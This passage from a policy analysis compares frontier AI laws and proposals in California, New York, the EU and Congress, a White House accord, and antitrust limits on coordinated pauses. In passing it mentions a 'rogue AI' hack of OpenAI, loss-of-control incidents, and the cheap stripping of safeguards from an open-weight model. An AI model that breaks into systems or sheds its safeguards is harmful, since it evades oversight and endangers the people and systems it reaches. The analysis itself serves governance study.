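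SB 53 nevertheless didn't cover a serious incident in its first year, the OpenAI break-in described earlier, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the gap a mistake. One likely reason for the gap is that a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, which breaking into a computer system rarely does. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

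New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act whose coverage depended partly on the cost of a training run. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, although New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. In all three, revenue matters only for the extra duties on large developers (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). California may still adjust which companies its law, SB 53, covers, since *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the choices the state faces in putting the law into practice.

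The EU AI Act makes the provider of a general-purpose model document how it works and give information to the companies that build on it. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. European Commission guidelines set the threshold for this at a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

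The Digital Markets Act is a competition law. The European Commission has named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as "gatekeepers" under it. Gatekeepers must, for example, let users change defaults and give rivals access to certain phone features, but the Act does not require them to check whether an AI model is safe. The Act can apply to cloud services and virtual assistants, and in November 2025 the Commission began to investigate whether to add Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

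The laws also differ in how much their fines would affect a rich company. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion at Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. A fixed maximum deters a developer less as it grows, though bad publicity and lawsuits may still worry it.

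### How the laws treat four firms

| Firm | California and New York | EU AI Act | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich developer, such as Anthropic | full duties | full duties for models it offers in the EU | no |
| Application firm that retrains an open-weight model | only if it uses 10²⁶ operations itself | responsible for the new model if retraining takes over a third of the original compute | no |
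| Distribution owner that licenses a model, such as Apple | no, the developer keeps the duties | duties for the product, but not usually for the model | yes, on competition |
| Developer that keeps its best model for internal use | yes, but mainly above $500m of revenue | mostly no | no |

Anthropic is the simplest case for regulators because its models and revenue are far above the thresholds and it has offices, auditors and public accounts. In this respect, high profits make a developer easier to reach.

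Cursor shows how much the choice of threshold matters for application firms. Moonshot's published figures imply that Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If Cursor's statement that its own work made up at least 85% of Composer 2.5 refers to training compute, Moonshot's share would be at most 15%, and the total would be around 4 × 10²⁵ operations or more. At that size, Cursor would be responsible for a model with presumed systemic risk in Europe, but Composer would not be a frontier model in California. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor wouldn't by itself change Composer's status in California, because the state counts affiliates' revenue but not their compute.

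Retraining can be dangerous at a far smaller scale. At $2 per chip-hour, the estimated $4,400 cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model would buy about 3 × 10²¹ operations, well below even the EU's lowest threshold. No compute threshold could catch this without also catching many students and small companies doing harmless work. Regulators have the best chance of preventing it before the original developer publishes the weights. Afterwards, they could require cloud companies to keep safeguards on the models they host, though someone with their own chips could avoid the rule.

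Apple licenses Gemini, so Google remains responsible for the underlying model. Apple chooses what Siri may do with someone's messages, and consumer protection and privacy laws apply to that choice. The Digital Markets Act may make Apple a less effective safety checkpoint. If Apple blocked a rival assistant from using iPhone features because it considered the assistant unsafe, it might have to show that the restriction was necessary and proportionate. Without such a test, though, Apple could block any competitor by calling it unsafe.

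The gap is most worrying for models that stay inside a company. In California, large developers must assess the risks of internal use and send the state summaries, normally every three months. The EU rules generally start to apply when a company places a model on the market. The preamble to the AI Act excludes a model used only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue over whether a model that writes the code for the next commercial model is "essential" to it.

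A revenue test can leave a developer without customers with fewer duties, however much money it has raised. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after working at OpenAI. The company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model above California's threshold, it would have the duties of a small developer, although its stated aim is to build superintelligence. A revenue test spares companies that can't afford compliance, but it also spares companies that have little revenue and could pay for compliance with money from investors.

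### Regulating companies instead of models

Some of these gaps arise because the rules depend on the size of individual models. The law could instead identify companies that do frontier work and regulate how they behave as a whole, much as bank regulators supervise a bank and not just its individual loans. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. As an illustration, they suggested covering companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

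Many important precautions apply to a whole company rather than to one model. A developer protects all its models with the same security team, and its staff may use an unfinished model months before it is named. Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. A developer behind the frontier can use distillation to get similar abilities with less compute, and a reasoning model performs better when it has more time to work on an answer. A test based on company spending would cover Safe Superintelligence if it spent enough, but not a small firm that fine-tunes a large open-weight model.

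A test based on company size could miss a small developer whose cheap model is dangerous. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos at cyberattacks, but its Chinese developer, Zhipu, had revenue of only about $43 million in 2024. An American regulator would struggle to inspect a Chinese company whatever the test. Large companies might also avoid the test by dividing their spending between partners. California's definition of an affiliate depends on control, so a cloud company with a large minority stake in a developer wouldn't normally count as one.

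Compute thresholds have critics too. In October David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress because it treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This concern is reasonable if the threshold is fixed, because more firms could afford to cross it as computing became cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a $14 million training run would cost $3.5 million after four years.

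The original FRONTIER Act tried to combine the two approaches. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the tiers in that version, which count a company's affiliates and cover the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Threshold | Main additional duties |
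|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | a model above 10²⁶ operations | reports on new models and safety incidents |
| Large | over $50m of revenue and at least $1bn of AI development spending | safety framework, yearly audit, registration, reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | over $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of AI development spending | continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

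Safe Superintelligence would still avoid the heavier duties as long as its revenue stayed under $50 million, however much it spent. Dropping the revenue condition from the middle tier would close that gap without affecting ordinary start-ups, since few spend $1 billion. The bill would also have let officials raise the thresholds as computing became cheaper, which addresses Sacks's objection. The summary includes no power to lower them if a cheaper kind of model turned out to be dangerous.

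Rules on security, internal use and the pace of development seem better applied to companies than to individual models. A model's abilities matter more for deciding whether the public should be able to download it. A law that looked only at the company or only at the model's abilities would leave a fairly obvious loophole.

### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing models and let the government block dangerous ones.

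| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
| Who tests models | government evaluators inside companies | independent organisations | independent organisations |
| Before release | models must meet federal safety standards | developer needs the government's approval | no binding federal safety standards |

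Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published draft text on 2 December, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to releases carried by Targeted News Service. MONITOR would revive the idea of licensing powerful models, which OpenAI openly advocated in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The act might change less than it seems to, because Hashim and colleagues write that requiring approval would in effect formalise what the Trump administration now does, although the president had ordered only voluntary reviews of new frontier models in June (Roll Call, 2026).

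Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Under SAFE, the government would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the tests would cover a developer that keeps its best model to itself. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to prevent some of the harms that their customers ignore.

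SAFE would also let the government limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing new models, and require human oversight of AI research, so officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research. None of the existing laws in the table above gives a regulator this power, which comes closest to the common rule on speed in Gan's model. A less ambitious bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have the government track such research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

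SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months, which means June 2028 if Congress passed the bill today. Jack Clark thinks it more likely than not that a model will fully train its successor by the end of that year.

Federal AI proposals have quickly moved away from overriding state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Their July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on the subjects it covered, such as audits and incident reports. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in the sponsors' November statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs,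 2026).

All three focus on developers, continuing the approach of the June draft. That draft left most companies that use AI outside its direct scope, as PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted. Focusing on developers is sensible for catastrophic risk, but it leaves everyday errors by application firms to courts, state laws and each industry's regulators.

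### Who signed the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers some of the same ground without legal force. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

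1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, which between them own the two largest clouds and the iPhone, did not sign the accord. They may have stayed out because it concerns frontier developers, but Nvidia signed although it earns its money mainly from chips, and Amazon released its own Ergo model two months later. The accord covers Nvidia and Google only when they train models, and places no obligations on Nvidia as a seller of chips or on Google as the owner of Android.

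Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were not new to the companies that signed. Gan expects that the agreement will not slow the race.

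The accord may still change how companies behave. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Audits could give Congress better evidence about which rules work. But a company could stop the audits without breaking any law if it decided they were too expensive, and companies with thin profits would have the most reason to stop.

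### Whether fewer companies are easier to govern

A regulator can supervise a few large developers much more closely than many small ones. If following one developer's work takes 20 evaluators, five developers need 100, which would already be hard to hire, and 50 developers need 1,000. SAFE's plan to put government staff inside companies would be practical with five developers but not with 50. Agreement is also easier among fewer parties. The accord needed only six signatures, so all the signatories could meet in one room.

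This advantage would disappear if competition spread the ability to build frontier models among dozens of companies, and open-weight models already weaken it. Concentration among cloud providers and chip makers could partly make up for the loss, because developers would still rent computing from a handful of suppliers.

The opposite danger is a company that the government can't do without. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to the military and NASA to cancel. SpaceX now owns xAI. If an AI developer became equally important to defence, hospitals and banks, a regulator would hesitate to suspend its main model even with good evidence that the model was dangerous.

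Competition among AI developers gave the government leverage in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but the government used it against a safeguard. The Pentagon could move most of its AI work to other suppliers within a few months, which made it easier to punish Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model.

A rich developer can also influence the rules while they are being written. Anthropic drafted a federal bill and circulated it in Congress, which few small developers could have done. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Hashim thinks the draft put the company's business interests first. Sacks, however, attacked the same draft for covering too many companies.

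Regulators and developers hire from the same small group of experts. Ziosi and colleagues' list of contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53 includes one who has since joined Anthropic, another who now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report and is now at OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but a regulator's staff may be reluctant to confront a developer they hope to work for later. The problem is worse if only one or two companies are hiring.

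On balance, a small group of developers looks easier to govern than one developer or many, provided the government could do without any given one of them. To make that possible, government departments must keep a second supplier ready, which costs money and works only while a second developer has a comparable model.

### When competition law gets in the way

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree to slow down together. It prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when rivals make a bare agreement to limit output, courts usually condemn it without weighing its benefits. A promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to delay their next models by six months could look like such an agreement, because each would be holding back a better product and customers might pay more for the existing ones.

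Good intentions may not be enough of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because it was up to Congress to decide whether competition itself was harmful.

Even an agreement to meet a stricter standard can attract antitrust scrutiny. In 2019, four car makers agreed with California to cut emissions by more than the federal government planned to require. The Justice Department opened an investigation and dropped it about five months later without taking action, but the episode would still make a cautious lawyer nervous about similar agreements.

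A developer could also face legal trouble for proposing a deal in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. A developer's statement that it would pause if its competitors did is slightly similar. Its purpose is very different, and prosecution seems unlikely, but the risk may lead companies to say less.

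Other kinds of cooperation are much safer. Developers can share methods for testing models, warn one another about attacks and jointly ask the government for help, as their employees did in "Pacing the Frontier". Each can also delay a model on its own, as Anthropic did in November. The regular meetings planned under the accord should cause little trouble if they deal with testing and security. If the companies discussed release dates or the size of training runs, the White House's approval wouldn't necessarily protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that encouragement from officials did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices.

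There are good reasons not to exempt everything companies call safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. AI developers could likewise agree on a weak standard and call it best practice, or design an expensive one to keep out new competitors. The companies with the most profit to protect would probably have the most influence over either standard.

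Congress could allow a narrow antitrust exception for AI developers to coordinate a pause, with officials attending the meetings and publishing the terms. The Defense Production Act already contains a similar exception, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow certain agreements that the government has sponsored and supervised for national defence.

A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one would work this way, and the limits in SAFE could too. The law wouldn't cover foreign developers unless their governments adopted similar rules, and an exemption from American antitrust law can't change that.
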